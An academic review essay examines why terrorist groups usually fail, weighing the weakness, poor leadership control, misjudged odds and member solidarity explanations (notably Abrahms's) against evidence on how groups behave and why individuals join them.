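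*Rebels without a Territory* (de la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca, 2012) gives the weakness argument its strongest form by arguing that whether a group holds territory depends mainly on the capacity of the state. The Red Army Faction understood from the start that it could never hold land in West Germany. In Peru, a much weaker state, the Shining Path controlled large parts of the Ayacucho region within a year of taking up arms. A strong state forces its opponents underground and is also hard to overthrow or coerce, whatever methods they use. State capacity would therefore confound the link between terrorism and failure, and a group like the Red Army Faction would have failed as a guerrilla army too.

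De la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca also compared how the same groups fought in different places. Among groups that ruled populated territory, bombings made up 11 percent of attacks outside their country's two largest cities and 35 percent inside them, where the state was stronger. These groups had the same leaders and beliefs in both places, but fought more like underground groups where they were weaker. Hezbollah's tactics changed in a similar way over time. De la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca (2011) report in *The repertoire of insurgent violence* that the group relied on bombs at first, moved to gun battles and mortar attacks after it gained territory in Lebanon, and went on using bombs in places it did not control.

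This is good evidence that weakness changes how groups fight, but not as good evidence that it changes whom they attack, since bombs can kill soldiers and raids can kill villagers. The two researchers treat bombings as typical of terrorism because a small team can carry them out in secret, whereas terrorism as defined here requires attacks on civilians. Their later book, *Underground Violence* (2024), defines terrorism by its underground nature. If terrorism is violence by groups that have to hide, it is almost by definition a weapon of the weak, and comparing groups could not show otherwise. Fortna likewise criticizes earlier work for building weakness into the definition.

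Death counts also complicate the argument. Using Asal and Rethemeyer's data, de la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca found that groups with territory had killed 166 people on average, compared with 15 for groups without it. In *The Nature of the Beast* (2008), Asal and Rethemeyer found that larger groups, groups with territory and groups with more allies were deadlier. Since stronger groups kill more people in total, the weakness argument can hold only if it means that weak groups devote a larger share of their limited effort to civilian targets. Even this version is hard to test. Shapiro warns that researchers may have estimated a group's size partly from how much violence it committed, which would make estimated size and deaths rise together even if actual size and deaths were unrelated.

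### How secrecy weakens control

Leaders of every large organization have difficulty getting subordinates to do what they are told, because subordinates have their own aims and information. This is called the principal-agent problem. A company can deal with it through audits, meetings and dismissals. A terrorist group needs similar tools, but each of them can help the police.

According to Shapiro's review, members may want more violence than is politically useful, waste money, or raise it in ways that turn local people against the group. Leaders can respond with expense reports, frequent messages or rules that require recruits to prove themselves through violence. But reports can fall into the wrong hands, and investigators can trace messages. Shapiro developed this argument in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), where he explains that leaders have to trade security against control.

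Supervising cells more closely can greatly increase a leader's risk of exposure. Suppose a leader supervises ten cells, and each contact with a cell carries a 1 percent risk of exposing the leader. Monthly contact means 120 contacts a year, and the chance of getting through all of them safely is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30 percent. Contact every three months means 40 contacts and raises that chance to about 67 percent, but each cell can then do as it likes for three months at a time. If better policing raises the risk per contact, the leader has to accept either less control or a greater chance of exposure. This also connects poor control with weakness, because a strong state makes supervision more dangerous.

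The problem can involve matters as ordinary as office equipment. The journalist Alan Cullison found a 1999 message on a computer that al-Qaeda had used in Kabul. In it, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the leader of an Egyptian militant group, scolded a subordinate in Yemen over his accounts, asking why he had bought a new fax machine and what had happened to the two old ones.

Researchers disagree about how far groups sacrifice efficiency for secrecy. Kilberg (2012), in *A Basic Model Explaining Terrorist Group Organizational Structure*, sorted 254 groups into four types, from loose markets to bureaucracies, and concluded that both the need for protection and the search for efficiency shape their structure. But Shapiro also reports a study in which Scott Helfstein and Dominick Wright found that six well-known attack networks had organized themselves for productivity and cohesion rather than for maximum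 secrecy. Six networks are a small sample, and networks that completed an attack may have been unusually willing to take risks.

Al-Qaeda in Iraq left some of the fullest evidence of how a violent group manages its members. In *An Economic Analysis of the Financial Records of al-Qa'ida in Iraq* (2010), Benjamin Bahney and colleagues at RAND examined captured accounts from Anbar province for 2005 and 2006, when the group was at its most powerful. It raised money through extortion, theft and black-market sales, and its administrators recorded transactions daily. It paid its members less than ordinary households in the province earned, although they faced a much higher risk of death than those households did. The researchers concluded that money was probably not the members' main reason for joining. Low pay may also have helped the leaders by putting off recruits who wanted only an income.

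The accounts support Shapiro's point about the drawbacks of control. Leaders who fully trusted their members would have had little need for such detailed books, and the books ended up with the group's enemies. But al-Qaeda in Iraq was still organized. It was a hierarchy that left many decisions to local units, and in 2006 its Anbar branch sent substantial sums to other provinces. The group was neither small nor poor, so it is a bad example of terrorism as a weapon of the weak.

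Al-Qaeda in Iraq is also a mixed example of poor control over violence. Shapiro cites its excessive violence against other Sunni organizations as a failure to control members, and many Sunni tribes in Anbar later joined the Americans against it. But some of its worst violence was policy. In a letter that became public in early 2004, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who would soon lead the group, proposed attacking Shia Muslims to start a sectarian war. Zawahiri, by then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, warned him in 2005 that such attacks were losing them the support of ordinary Muslims, but the attacks continued. Al-Qaeda's central leaders had failed to control their Iraqi branch, but Zarqawi's men were following his policy when they attacked Shia civilians.

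In *Explaining Terrorism* (2015), Max Abrahms and Philip Potter argued that ordinary fighters have stronger incentives than their leaders to harm civilians, so groups with weak leadership will attack civilians more. They compared militant groups from a dataset of 118 ethnic political organizations in the Middle East and North Africa between 1980 and 2004, and found that those without centralized leadership were more likely to attack civilians.

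They also studied drone strikes in the Afghanistan-Pakistan border region and found that when strikes damaged a group's leadership, its violence became less selective. Their third piece of evidence was the al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, a Palestinian group that turned to terrorism during the uprising that began in 2000. They argued that pressure on the group's leaders allowed low-ranking members who already wanted to attack civilians to do so.

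The drone evidence is the most useful because it compares the same groups before and after they lost leaders. It is still imperfect, since strikes may come when fighting is already getting worse. Shapiro's review also covers a study by Patrick Johnston, which compared successful attempts to kill insurgent leaders with failed ones and found that the successes reduced violence. This can be consistent with the drone evidence if a group that loses its leader carries out fewer attacks but aims a larger share of them at civilians.

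A group can be badly controlled without being weak. In *Inside Rebellion* (2007), Jeremy Weinstein argued that rebel groups with easy money, for example from diamonds or foreign backers, attract opportunists whom their leaders cannot restrain. Groups without such money have to recruit people who believe in the cause, and these recruits are easier to discipline. If he is right, the worst-controlled groups will often be relatively rich, and researchers who measure strength by resources could mistake them for strong groups.

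Fortna adds that most of the abuse Weinstein describes is not terrorism. Weinstein is explaining violence that rebels use to control the local population, not to influence a wider audience, and that spreads when leaders cannot restrain it. Leaders' lack of control explains looting and revenge killings in a village better than it explains a long bombing campaign, which needs money, planning and coordination, unless local commanders can organize one without their leaders' approval.

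### Groups that misjudge their chances

Weakness does not explain why a group starts a campaign that it will probably lose, since many weak groups with a grievance never start one. In *Why Terrorists Overestimate the Odds of Victory*, Abrahms and Karolina Lula argue that militants overestimate their chances because they draw lessons from famous victories over stronger powers without noticing that the winners mostly attacked soldiers. Osama bin Laden often spoke of the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan and the American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia, but in each case the violence that mattered most was against troops.

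Selection can make this overconfidence look more widespread than it is. Suppose 1,000 aggrieved groups each have a 4 percent chance of winning through terrorism. Their estimates of that chance average 4 percent but vary widely, and only the 100 groups that estimate 10 percent or more begin. About four of them win. All 100 overestimated their chances, although the 1,000 groups as a whole did not.

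A group begins a campaign when its estimate of its chance of success is at least as high as the chance it requires. Even if the errors in these estimates average zero across all groups, the groups that begin will overestimate their chances on average, because a large positive error makes a group more likely to begin. Bidders in an auction have the same problem, since the winner is often the person who most overestimated what the item was worth.

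This kind of error can explain why groups accept such poor odds, but it does not make the odds worse. In the example, the 900 groups that did not use terrorism would also have won only 4 percent of the time if they had. Error adds to the failure rate only if the people who misjudge their prospects also plan badly, choose foolish targets or miss chances to settle.

Some militants have complained about this. Crenshaw quotes William Mackey Lomasney, a nineteenth-century Irish American revolutionary, who called a rival faction's bombers "stupid blundering fools" and thought they were making the cause look ridiculous. Lomasney died in 1884 while trying to blow up London Bridge. Established groups also tried to keep such people out. Boris Savinkov, who led a Russian terrorist organization before the revolution, told one eager applicant that the work was mostly dull observation.

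John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, has collected case studies of more recent plots. Shortly after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, he and Stewart, in *Hapless, disorganized and irrational*, reviewed 52 cases of Islamist terrorism aimed at the United States since September 11. No plotter in those cases had managed to make and set off a bomb. Words such as "incompetent", "amateurish" and "gullible" were much more common in the case studies than the official language about patient and determined enemies. Many plotters could not explain how killing a few random people would help their cause.

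Plotters who get caught are a biased sample, because the police catch careless people more easily than careful ones. In ten of the cases, FBI informants had supplied fake bombs to people who might never have got hold of a real one. But the bias is limited, because a skilled plotter who escapes the police goes on to attack, and attacks are hard to miss. Between the September 11 attacks and the Boston Marathon bombing, Islamist terrorists killed 16 people in the United States, 13 of them at the Fort Hood army base in Texas. So there cannot have been many skilled plotters at large, unless most of them gave up or went abroad.

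The cases are weaker evidence about organized groups. People acting essentially alone were responsible for all 16 deaths, and Mueller and Stewart cite Abrahms's finding that lone attackers carried out only two of the 1,900 deadliest terrorist attacks of the previous four decades. The United States had hundreds of terrorist incidents in the 1970s, most of them bombings, so organized Americans with a cause could build bombs. Incompetence probably explains why many amateurs achieve nothing, but it doesn't explain well why groups that kept up effective attacks for decades still failed to get what they wanted.

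### What the view predicts

If weakness explains the record, groups that use terrorism should have been weaker than groups that do not, before either began to fight. In the notation used earlier, *E*[*Y*₀ | *T*=1] should be lower than *E*[*Y*₀ | *T*=0], meaning that the terrorist groups would have won less often even without terrorism. The gap in success should then shrink when researchers compare groups of equal strength. If *S* is a group's strength before its first attack, then

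*E*[*Y* | *T*=1, *S*=*s*] − *E*[*Y* | *T*=0, *S*=*s*]

should on average be closer to zero than the raw gap. In the invented example of 1,000 groups it is exactly zero. A gap that remained would mean either that terrorism does harm or that the measure of strength had missed something important.

If poor control matters too, then among equally strong groups, those with weaker leadership should attack civilians more and win less often. A fair test would therefore have to measure leadership as well as strength.

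Shapiro thinks even Abrahms's larger 2012 study leaves the main question open, because groups may attack civilians when they see no other way to succeed. But Fortna (2023), in *Is Terrorism Really a Weapon of the Weak?*, found little sign that weaker rebel groups use more terrorism than stronger ones, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the weakness argument.

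## The view that terrorist groups serve their members' need to belong

A weak or badly controlled group may still be trying to win, but Abrahms (2008) argued in *What Terrorists Really Want* that most terrorist groups put their own survival ahead of their cause. He held that people take part in terrorism mainly to form close ties with other members. If he is right, most of these groups would have failed with any method, because their members were not there mainly for political success.

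He does not think terrorists are irrational. Psychiatric studies find that most of them are normal, so he concludes that researchers have misunderstood what terrorists want. Some of his evidence concerns individual recruits, but his argument rests mainly on seven patterns in how groups behave.

This view also weakens the conclusion of his own 2006 study that terrorist groups failed because they attacked civilians. If a group is not trying hard to win, its failure is weak evidence that its tactic could not work.

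### How an organization can fail and keep its members

Abrahms took the idea from organization theory. On his account, early theorists such as Max Weber and Frederick Taylor assumed that members take part in an organization to achieve its official goal. Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, rejected this in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). He argued that people weigh what they get from an organization against what they give up for it, and that these rewards often have little to do with the official goal. He thought the most important reward was the "condition of communion", the sense of solidarity that comes from belonging. Later theorists who followed him developed the natural systems model, in which members take part mainly for solidarity, whatever the official goal.

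A simple inequality shows how this could work in a terrorist group. Suppose a member stays as long as

Δ*p* × *V* + *S* > *C*

where *V* is the value the member places on political victory, Δ*p* is how much this one person raises the group's chance of winning, *S* is the satisfaction of belonging, and *C* is the cost in danger and lost opportunities. Victory counts for so little because everyone on the group's side would enjoy it, including people who stayed at home. If *V* is 1,000 and one member raises the odds by a thousandth, the political part is worth 1. With a cost of 20, nobody would stay for politics alone. A member who gets 25 from belonging would stay even if the group had no chance at all.

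So an organization can miss its goal for decades and still satisfy its members. But the inequality does not imply that it will miss its goal. One soldier also makes almost no difference to a war, and many soldiers fight for their friends, yet armies win wars. Abrahms replies in a footnote that armies build comradeship in order to fight better, while terrorist groups regularly sacrifice their political goals for it. His evidence for that difference is the seven puzzles, and the table gives his explanation of each.

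| What groups do | How it keeps the group going |
|---|---|
| Attack civilians without political success | Governments harden, so the conflict continues |
| Choose terrorism early and avoid peaceful politics | The group does not dissolve into an ordinary party |
| Refuse compromise | No settlement removes the reason for the group |
| Change their political aims | No concession can satisfy all of them |
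| Leave attacks unclaimed | The group avoids reprisals that might destroy it |
| Fight groups with the same cause | Fewer rivals compete for members |
| Refuse to disband | The members stay together |

A year later, Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009) answered Abrahms in the same journal with *What Makes Terrorists Tick*. They welcomed his list of weaknesses in the strategic model but thought he had rejected the model without enough evidence. They argued that all seven kinds of conduct can be understood as strategic when researchers look inside the group, particularly at how leaders relate to their constituents. The political scientists Hillel Frisch and Paul Staniland also contributed to the exchange, and Abrahms replied.

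Their objection has merit because leaders also need recruits, money and hiding places, and they compete with other groups for all three. An attack that makes a government concession less likely may still help leaders keep their supporters.

### Failure, early violence and refusal to settle

For the puzzle of political failure, Abrahms cites his earlier finding that no group that mainly attacked civilians succeeded, and adds evidence from opinion polls. After the IRA attacked the British public, for example, people in Britain became less willing to withdraw from Northern Ireland. He reports similar shifts after attacks in Egypt, Indonesia, Israel, Jordan, the Philippines and Russia.

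A terrorist group's failure to win concessions is puzzling only if it wanted them. It may instead have wanted to provoke the government, as Klein argues in *Rethinking Terrorism as a Strategy of Provocation*, or to gain publicity. But these aims don't explain why groups that did demand concessions kept using a method that made concessions less likely.

Abrahms also claims that terrorist groups never use terrorism as a last resort. His main case is Italy, where the sociologist Donatella della Porta and the political scientist Sidney Tarrow found that terrorism was part of the protests of the late 1960s and early 1970s from the beginning, although peaceful protest was legal. He adds that countries with more freedom of speech and association have more terrorist groups, and that only the most oppressive states have none.

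The word "never" is too strong, since the African National Congress campaigned peacefully for half a century before it took up arms. The strategic model also doesn't strictly require violence to be a last resort, because a tiny party with no hope of winning elections could compare its options and choose violence at once. Part of the link between terrorism and freedom may also exist because the databases rely on media reports.

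His related claim that groups seldom become peaceful parties looks even weaker. By RAND's count, more than two-fifths of the groups that ended between 1968 and 2006 did so by moving into politics. Abrahms cites the view that no peace process has turned a major terrorist organization into a completely nonviolent party. But Colombia's M-19, which he mentions elsewhere, gave up its weapons in 1990 and became a legal party. Gustavo Petro, a former M-19 member, became Colombia's president in 2022.

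The refusal to compromise is harder to explain. Some groups with moderate aims still reject offers that would give them much of what they ask for. The al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades said they wanted a Palestinian state in the West Bank and Gaza. In January 2001 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Barak, offered Gaza and most of the West Bank, and according to Abrahms the Brigades responded with an unprecedented wave of attacks. He argues that even a group with extreme aims should prefer getting part of what it wants to a deadlock, and that negotiators can nearly always find a way to divide or trade what is in dispute.

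A group might have a strategic reason to refuse a deal if it distrusts the government, because disarming gives up its means of enforcing the deal. But if the group has little chance of winning, its distrust has to be extreme to justify fighting on. Suppose complete victory is worth 100 and the group has a 4 percent chance of it, so fighting is worth 4. A deal that delivers half of what the group wants is worth 50 if the government honors it. The group should then accept if it sees more than an 8 percent chance that the government will keep its word, and the losses from fighting lower that threshold further.

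Extreme distrust may have been reasonable in Barak's case. He was about to face an election, which he lost on February 6 to Ariel Sharon, who opposed the offer. Barak was also negotiating with Yasser Arafat's Palestinian Authority rather than with the Brigades, whose local commanders could expect little from the deal. The calculation above treats the group and its community as one, but a deal worth 50 to Palestinians in general could be worth nothing to a commander who would lose his position, and less than nothing if his fighters left him for Hamas. Chenoweth and colleagues draw attention to relationships of this kind.

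None of this requires the commander to care about companionship. In later work with Philip Potter, Abrahms himself blamed the same group's terrorism on weak leadership.

### Changing aims and unclaimed attacks

Action Directe, a left-wing French group of the 1980s, moved rapidly between opposing Israel, nuclear energy and the Catholic Church, and researchers at RAND called it a "chameleon organization". If members join to achieve a political program, the program should stay fairly stable. Abrahms thinks the members of such a group care more about having a struggle than about which one.

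A leader looking for supporters might change the program in the same way, as leaders of small political parties sometimes do. This explanation would be more convincing if the new causes had attracted many new members, but Action Directe remained small.

Some of Abrahms's other examples show less change than he suggests. ETA, the Basque separatist group, wanted an independent Basque country under both the Franco dictatorship and the democratic government that followed, yet Abrahms describes its aims as contradictory because it fought both. The Abu Nidal Organization, a Palestinian group, attacked Syria repeatedly in the 1980s and then went to work for it "almost overnight". That is a real reversal, but a wish for money and a safe base explains it at least as well as friendship does.

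Al-Qaida is the most important case, since it moved from fighting the Soviets in Afghanistan to local wars in several countries and then to attacks on the United States. Abul-Walid, one of its strategists, complained that its hasty changes of target amounted to "random chaos". His complaint supports Abrahms's description of al-Qaida, but it also shows that at least one senior member cared whether the strategy made sense.

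Abrahms gives a worldwide rate for only one of the seven puzzles, unclaimed attacks. He calculated from RAND's data that unknown perpetrators had carried out 64 percent of terrorist attacks since 1968, and that about three in four attacks went unclaimed after September 11, 2001. A government can hardly give in to a demand if it does not know who is making it. *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* (2016) puts the share of claimed attacks even lower, at about one in seven. One of its examples is the November 2008 Mumbai attack, in which ten men killed 160 people and no known group took credit.

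Even when no group claims an attack, the government can usually guess who did it and why if only one group is bombing the country over one issue. In Iraq after 2003 it often could not, because Sunni and Shia groups with opposed aims were attacking at the same time. The rate also includes cases in which investigators never found out who was responsible.

A leader can have good political reasons not to claim an attack. A claim may invite retaliation or expose a foreign sponsor, and it can alienate supporters when the victims are civilians. Abrahms agrees that silence protects a group from reprisals, and treats this as evidence that survival comes before politics. But a group also has to survive long enough to win, so both models predict some silence. *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming*, which Abrahms wrote with Justin Conrad, explains anonymous attacks strategically, so by 2016 he no longer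 needed the social explanation for them.

### Fighting rivals and refusing to disband

Groups with the same cause sometimes kill each other. In the mid-1980s the Tamil Tigers attacked other Tamil organizations that wanted a separate state, and in 1986 they largely destroyed one of them, TELO. Abrahms writes that the Tigers were not targeting the Sri Lankan government in this period. That is an exaggeration, since they had killed 13 soldiers in an ambush in July 1983 and continued to fight the army. But they did use fighters and weapons against people who shared their goal.

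The obvious strategic reason for militant groups to fight each other is to gain power after victory. Abrahms considers this motive in Algeria, where the FLN and a rival nationalist group, the MNA, fought each other while both were fighting France. He cites the historian Benjamin Stora, who found that the two did not disagree about what kind of society an independent Algeria should be, but they could still disagree about who would govern it. The FLN won and ruled Algeria as the only legal party until 1989.

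Hafez, in *Fratricidal Rebels*, compares explanations based on power and resources with one based on ideas, and argues that ideological extremity is central to fighting between rebel groups. This is a problem for Abrahms's view, because if members cared mostly about one another's company, the extremity of their ideas should have little to do with whom they fight. Conrad and Greene found that more political competition within a country makes terrorist attacks more severe on average. This supports the view that rivalry shapes violence, although it concerns the severity of attacks in general, not attacks on rivals.

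The fighting in Algeria and Sri Lanka also counts against the idea that such conduct explains failure. The FLN achieved independence, and the Tigers gained control of territory, which Abrahms counted as a success in 2006. Eliminating rivals may even have helped by leaving one organization in charge of each movement.

The last puzzle is that groups continue after years of failure, and even after their grievance is gone. Abrahms's best-known case is the Red Army Faction, a West German group that had fought partly in the name of Vietnam. Citing a study by Klaus Wasmund, he reports that the end of the war left its members needing to find a "suitable revolutionary subject". They took up the Palestinian cause instead of disbanding.

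The change was less sudden than this makes it sound. The Red Army Faction's founders had trained with Palestinian militants in Jordan in 1970, five years before the war in Vietnam ended. They also wanted a revolution in West Germany and saw both wars as parts of a struggle against American power. The group could therefore have shifted its focus from Vietnam to Palestine without changing its basic aim. Similarly, Hezbollah did not disband when Israel left southern Lebanon in 2000, but its 1985 manifesto had also called for an Islamic government in Lebanon, which had not been established.

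Abrahms has a better argument about groups that keep failing. Mistaken optimism could explain why they began, but the political scientist James Fearon, whom Abrahms cites, argued that after a few years of war both sides should have an accurate idea of each other's strength and determination.

But members of an illegal group cannot simply resign. They may face prison if they come home and death if their comrades suspect them of informing. Even a member who gets nothing from the group's politics or friendships may stay if they expect twenty years in prison after leaving. Many groups also give up. The Red Army Faction announced its dissolution in 1998 without having achieved its revolution.

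### Abrahms's later defense

Abrahms (2010) returned to the dispute in *What Makes Terrorists Tick?*, a review of Audrey Cronin's book on how terrorism ends. He cited her finding that most groups choose not to negotiate, and that those that do are usually responding to threats to the organization rather than pursuing its cause. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, for example, increased their attacks after the Oslo Accords, though he thought the agreement would clearly have advanced their territorial aims. He concluded that social factors tend to matter more than political ones in how terrorism begins and ends.

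Cronin did not take a side between the two models, and some of the evidence he borrowed from her suggests motives other than belonging. She writes that negotiations are unlikely to succeed when violence has become part of the members' identity or livelihood, but a livelihood is an economic reason to fight. The review also mentions Abu Sayyaf, a Philippine group that turned to ordinary crime, which suggests an interest in money as much as in comradeship.

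More damagingly for Abrahms, Cronin thought groups most often gave up terrorism because of public backlash against the violence. After the Real IRA killed 29 people in Omagh, Northern Ireland, in August 1998, local people turned against it. Al-Qaida lost much of its support in Jordan after bombings in Amman killed 60 people in November 2005. A group that can collapse when its community turns away has to pay attention to that community, as Chenoweth and colleagues had argued. Abrahms could reply that the backlash works by cutting off new recruits and shaming existing ones, so that people no longer want to belong to the group. The two accounts are hard to separate, because losing supporters would damage both the group's cause and its social life.

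### Gwern Branwen's extension

In *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that groups know of options that would do far more damage than their usual attacks but rarely use them. He thinks people who wanted above all to hurt their enemy would not behave like this, but people who wanted friends and status might.

The argument assumes that a political group should want to do as much damage as it can. If Abrahms was right in 2006 that killing civilians hardens governments, a sensible group would often hold back. It might also hold back to keep its own supporters, as Ayman al-Zawahiri urged al-Qaeda in Iraq to do. Many groups are also not competent enough to do more. The essay itself reports another explanation for low spending on attacks, that middlemen keep part of the money. Restraint is therefore weak evidence for a social motive unless a group could have done more,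 expected to benefit politically from doing so and still chose not to.

Branwen's most striking case is the end of Black September, the unit of the Palestinian organization Fatah that carried out the Munich attack. The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman heard the story from a Fatah general who had helped plan the unit's breakup. By 1973 Fatah's leaders wanted to shut the unit down but feared that its roughly one hundred members would not stop. So they brought about a hundred young women to Beirut and introduced them to the men. Any man who married received $3,000, an apartment and a nonviolent job, and another $5,000 if the couple had a baby within a year. According to the general, all the men married, and afterwards none would agree even to travel abroad, for fear of arrest.

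If the account is accurate, it supports the idea that personal ties can keep people in a violent group and that new ties can draw them out. But the men were also offered money, housing and work, so nobody can tell how much the marriages contributed. The leaders, meanwhile, behaved as the strategic model predicts, using the unit for a political purpose and closing it when it no longer served them.

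### From survival to belonging

Abrahms reasons largely by elimination. In this argument, the groups' conduct does not fit a political motive and their members are not irrational, so they must want something else, and companionship is the best candidate. The argument works only if it considers every possible motive. Writing partly in response to Abrahms, the former CIA analyst Paul Pillar named several others in Cato Unbound's *Terrorism Involves Methods, Not Objectives* (2010), including revenge, obedience to what the attackers believe is God's will, and a wish to show that the group still exists. Money, fear of prison and a leader's love of power are also possible motives.

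On Abrahms's own reading, all seven puzzles help the group survive. Survival is useful for nearly all of these purposes. A leader who wants power, a member who wants revenge and a member who wants friends all have reason to keep the group alive, so its efforts to survive cannot show which of these motives is typical.

Abrahms compares his method with the way economists infer preferences from choices. A shopper who buys apples when pears cost the same probably prefers apples. The inference fails if the shop had no pears, or if someone else wrote the shopping list. Similarly, members of a secret group may have no safe way to leave, and leaders often make the choices that Abrahms uses to infer what members want. He therefore needs separate evidence about the members to infer their motives from the group's conduct. He offers some, but grants that the field lacks the representative samples and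 controlled studies needed to establish causes firmly.

A rough calculation with invented percentages shows how strongly conduct alone can support the social explanation. Suppose a group held together by belonging would refuse a settlement 90 percent of the time, and a political group worried about rivals would refuse 75 percent of the time. A refusal then favors the social explanation by only 1.2 to 1. Seven independent puzzles of the same strength would favor it by about 3.6 to 1, since 1.2⁷ is about 3.6. But avoiding peaceful politics, refusing settlements and refusing to disband are close to being the same behavior. If they count as one, the figure falls to about 2.5 to 1. Real percentages would also give weak support whenever both explanations predict the conduct.

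The reply from internal politics can make the strategic model hard to test. If "strategic" covers a leader's position, followers' loyalty and competition with rivals as well as the official cause, hardly any behavior could count against the model. Its defenders would have to predict when leaders will refuse a deal, for example that they will refuse more often when a rival is gaining supporters. The social view needs a similar prediction, such as that groups whose members are closer friends will reject offers that equally strong groups facing the same rivals would accept.

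The choice of cases is a further problem. Abrahms drew on the records of dozens of groups, but he used different groups to illustrate different puzzles and, except for unclaimed attacks, did not count how often each kind of conduct occurs. His examples of stubborn, changeable and quarrelsome groups therefore need not be typical. Selection also favors stubborn groups, because a group that accepts an early compromise soon stops being a terrorist group and leaves less evidence than one that refuses for thirty years.

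Peaceful organizations would have made a useful comparison. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio. After a successful vaccine appeared in 1955, it kept its organization and volunteers and began working to prevent birth defects. Like the Red Army Faction, it changed its cause, but it had just helped to defeat polio. Members' attachment to an organization may therefore explain why it outlives its purpose but not why it fails. To connect belonging with failure, researchers would have to show that the conduct Abrahms describes is more common among groups that lost than among similar groups that won.

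## Why individuals join, and what their motives explain

Abrahms also cited studies of individual members, from al-Qaida to the IRA, to support his view that people join for companionship. Some of these studies are better evidence of how people joined than of why, and one did not examine joining at all.

### Sageman's jihadists

Much of the evidence comes from Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist who had worked with Afghan fighters as a CIA officer in the 1980s. For *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004), he used court records, press reports and other public sources to compile biographies of 172 people in al-Qaida and allied groups. He concluded that for most of them social bonds came before ideological commitment. In a later sample of about 400, 68 percent had friends in the movement or joined with friends, and another 20 percent had close relatives in it.

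Sageman's figures only partly fit Abrahms's description of the typical recruit as a socially isolated young man. About 80 percent of the 172 men were immigrants, or children of immigrants, who had not settled into the non-Muslim countries where they lived. But 73 percent of the larger sample were married, and PBS reported that 90 percent came from caring, intact families. Many of these men had friends even though they were cut off from the society around them.

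Pinkley (2005), in a review of *Understanding Terror Networks*, quoted Sageman's own warnings that the people with enough information on record were not representative of the rest, and that the greatest limit of the data was the lack of a control group. Many Muslim students in Europe were homesick and made friends at a mosque. Unless researchers know how many of them never joined a terrorist group, they cannot tell whether homesickness and friendship set the recruits apart.

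Sageman told the Senate Homeland Security Committee in 2007 that recruits were idealistic young people who sought "glory and thrills" by trying to build a utopia, and that friendship and kinship mobilized them. On this account, friends helped people into the movement, but recruits were mostly looking for something other than friendship. Sageman (2014) later argued in *The Stagnation in Terrorism Research* that scholars were no closer to knowing what leads a person to political violence.

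### The Guantanamo records

Abrahms also cites a study of 516 Guantanamo Bay detainees, writing that knowing an al-Qaida member predicted turning to terrorism significantly better than believing in jihad did. The study, *An Assessment of 516 Combatant Status Review Tribunal (CSRT) Unclassified Summaries* (Felter and Brachman, 2007), does not support this. Felter and Brachman coded short government summaries of the case for holding each man. They did not interview the detainees or compare them with people who had stayed out of terrorism. Of the 516 summaries, 321 mentioned a connection to an extremist and 98 mentioned a commitment to violent jihad.

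They then tested which details tended to appear together, holding the other recorded traits constant. The table gives the increase in the chance that a summary described the man in each role.

| Detail in the summary | Fighter | Support role, such as cook or driver |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to violent jihad | 17 points | 12 points |
| Connection to an extremist | 10 points | 19 points |

Commitment was therefore the better predictor of being a fighter, and connections better predicted a support role. These differences may be due to chance, because each figure has a standard error of about four or five points. Neither commitment nor connections predicted whether a man had taken part in hostilities.

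The summaries are also poor evidence of what detainees believed. Officials could often establish whom a man knew, but 81 percent of the summaries contained nothing about his commitment, and he may have been committed all the same. Almost a quarter of the detainees were Afghans, and knowing a member of the Taliban was not unusual in a country the Taliban governed. *How a Military Officer's Sworn Declaration Sheds New Light on Guantanamo's Flawed Detention System* (Hafetz, 2007) describes the declaration of Stephen Abraham, an army reserve officer who had worked on the tribunals. He swore that the tribunals relied on generic and outdated information and suppressed evidence that helped detainees.

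### Friends as a motive and as a way in

Abrahms's article cites interviews with 1,100 members of terrorist groups in Turkey, who were ten times more likely to say they had joined "because their friends were members" than because of the group's ideology. Abrahms took this from a 2007 presentation by the terrorism scholar Alex Schmid. The ratio does not show how common either answer was, since it could be 50 percent against 5 or 10 percent against 1. People in custody also have a reason to blame their friends, because following friends sounds less dangerous than believing in armed revolution.

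Recruits who honestly say they joined because of friends may be describing how they got in rather than why they wanted to. Suppose 10,000 people sympathize with a banned group. Only the 1,000 who know a member can join, and only half of those want to, because they care enough about the cause to risk prison. If one in fifty of these 500 joins, the group gains ten recruits who all joined for the cause, even though they all got in through someone they knew.

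Secret groups have good reason to recruit through friends, because a friend can vouch that a newcomer is not an informer. Felter and Brachman note that trainees usually needed a sponsor who was already involved, and had to be screened, before they could enter the Afghan training camps.

The DHKP/C, a Turkish Marxist group, surveyed candidates for senior membership about their contacts and politics, and the authorities later captured the results. Friends had drawn in 32 percent of the candidates, relatives had introduced another 24 percent, and 15 percent had come through the group's publications. But 41 percent had been involved with a left-wing party before they joined. The candidates were writing for the group's leaders, so they may have exaggerated their politics, just as prisoners may play theirs down. As candidates for promotion, they were also probably more committed than the average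 recruit.

Other Turkish evidence points to more varied reasons for joining. The Star newspaper column *Örgüte katılım sebepleri ve mankurtlaştırma* summarizes a study by Süleyman Özeren and colleagues of recruits to the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. Propaganda and family problems each accounted for 17 percent of recruits, ethnic feeling for 12 percent, and unemployment and economic problems for 11 percent. Another 11 percent joined after being abducted or threatened, so one cannot infer what they wanted from their membership.

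Abrahms also cites the sociologist Robert White, who found that nearly half of the IRA members he interviewed had been unaware of discrimination against Catholics in Northern Ireland. The IRA's public statements often mentioned this discrimination, but the finding is less surprising given that White's study, *Political Violence by the Nonaggrieved*, set out to explain people without an obvious grievance of their own. Members could also support the IRA's main aim, ending British rule and uniting Ireland, without knowing how councils in Northern Ireland allocated houses. In an earlier article, from 1989, White argued that state repression had moved many people from peaceful protest to the IRA.

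### A Red Brigades leader

Abrahms includes the Red Brigades, an Italian Marxist group, among those whose members gave social reasons for joining. *Interview With a Terrorist by Vocation* (Orsini, 2013) describes a very different member, whom Orsini calls Antonio. "I felt I had a mission to accomplish," Antonio told him. He left his wife and daughter without explanation in 1977, went underground and became one of the group's leaders. He later spent more than 32 years in prison and still believed in the revolution.

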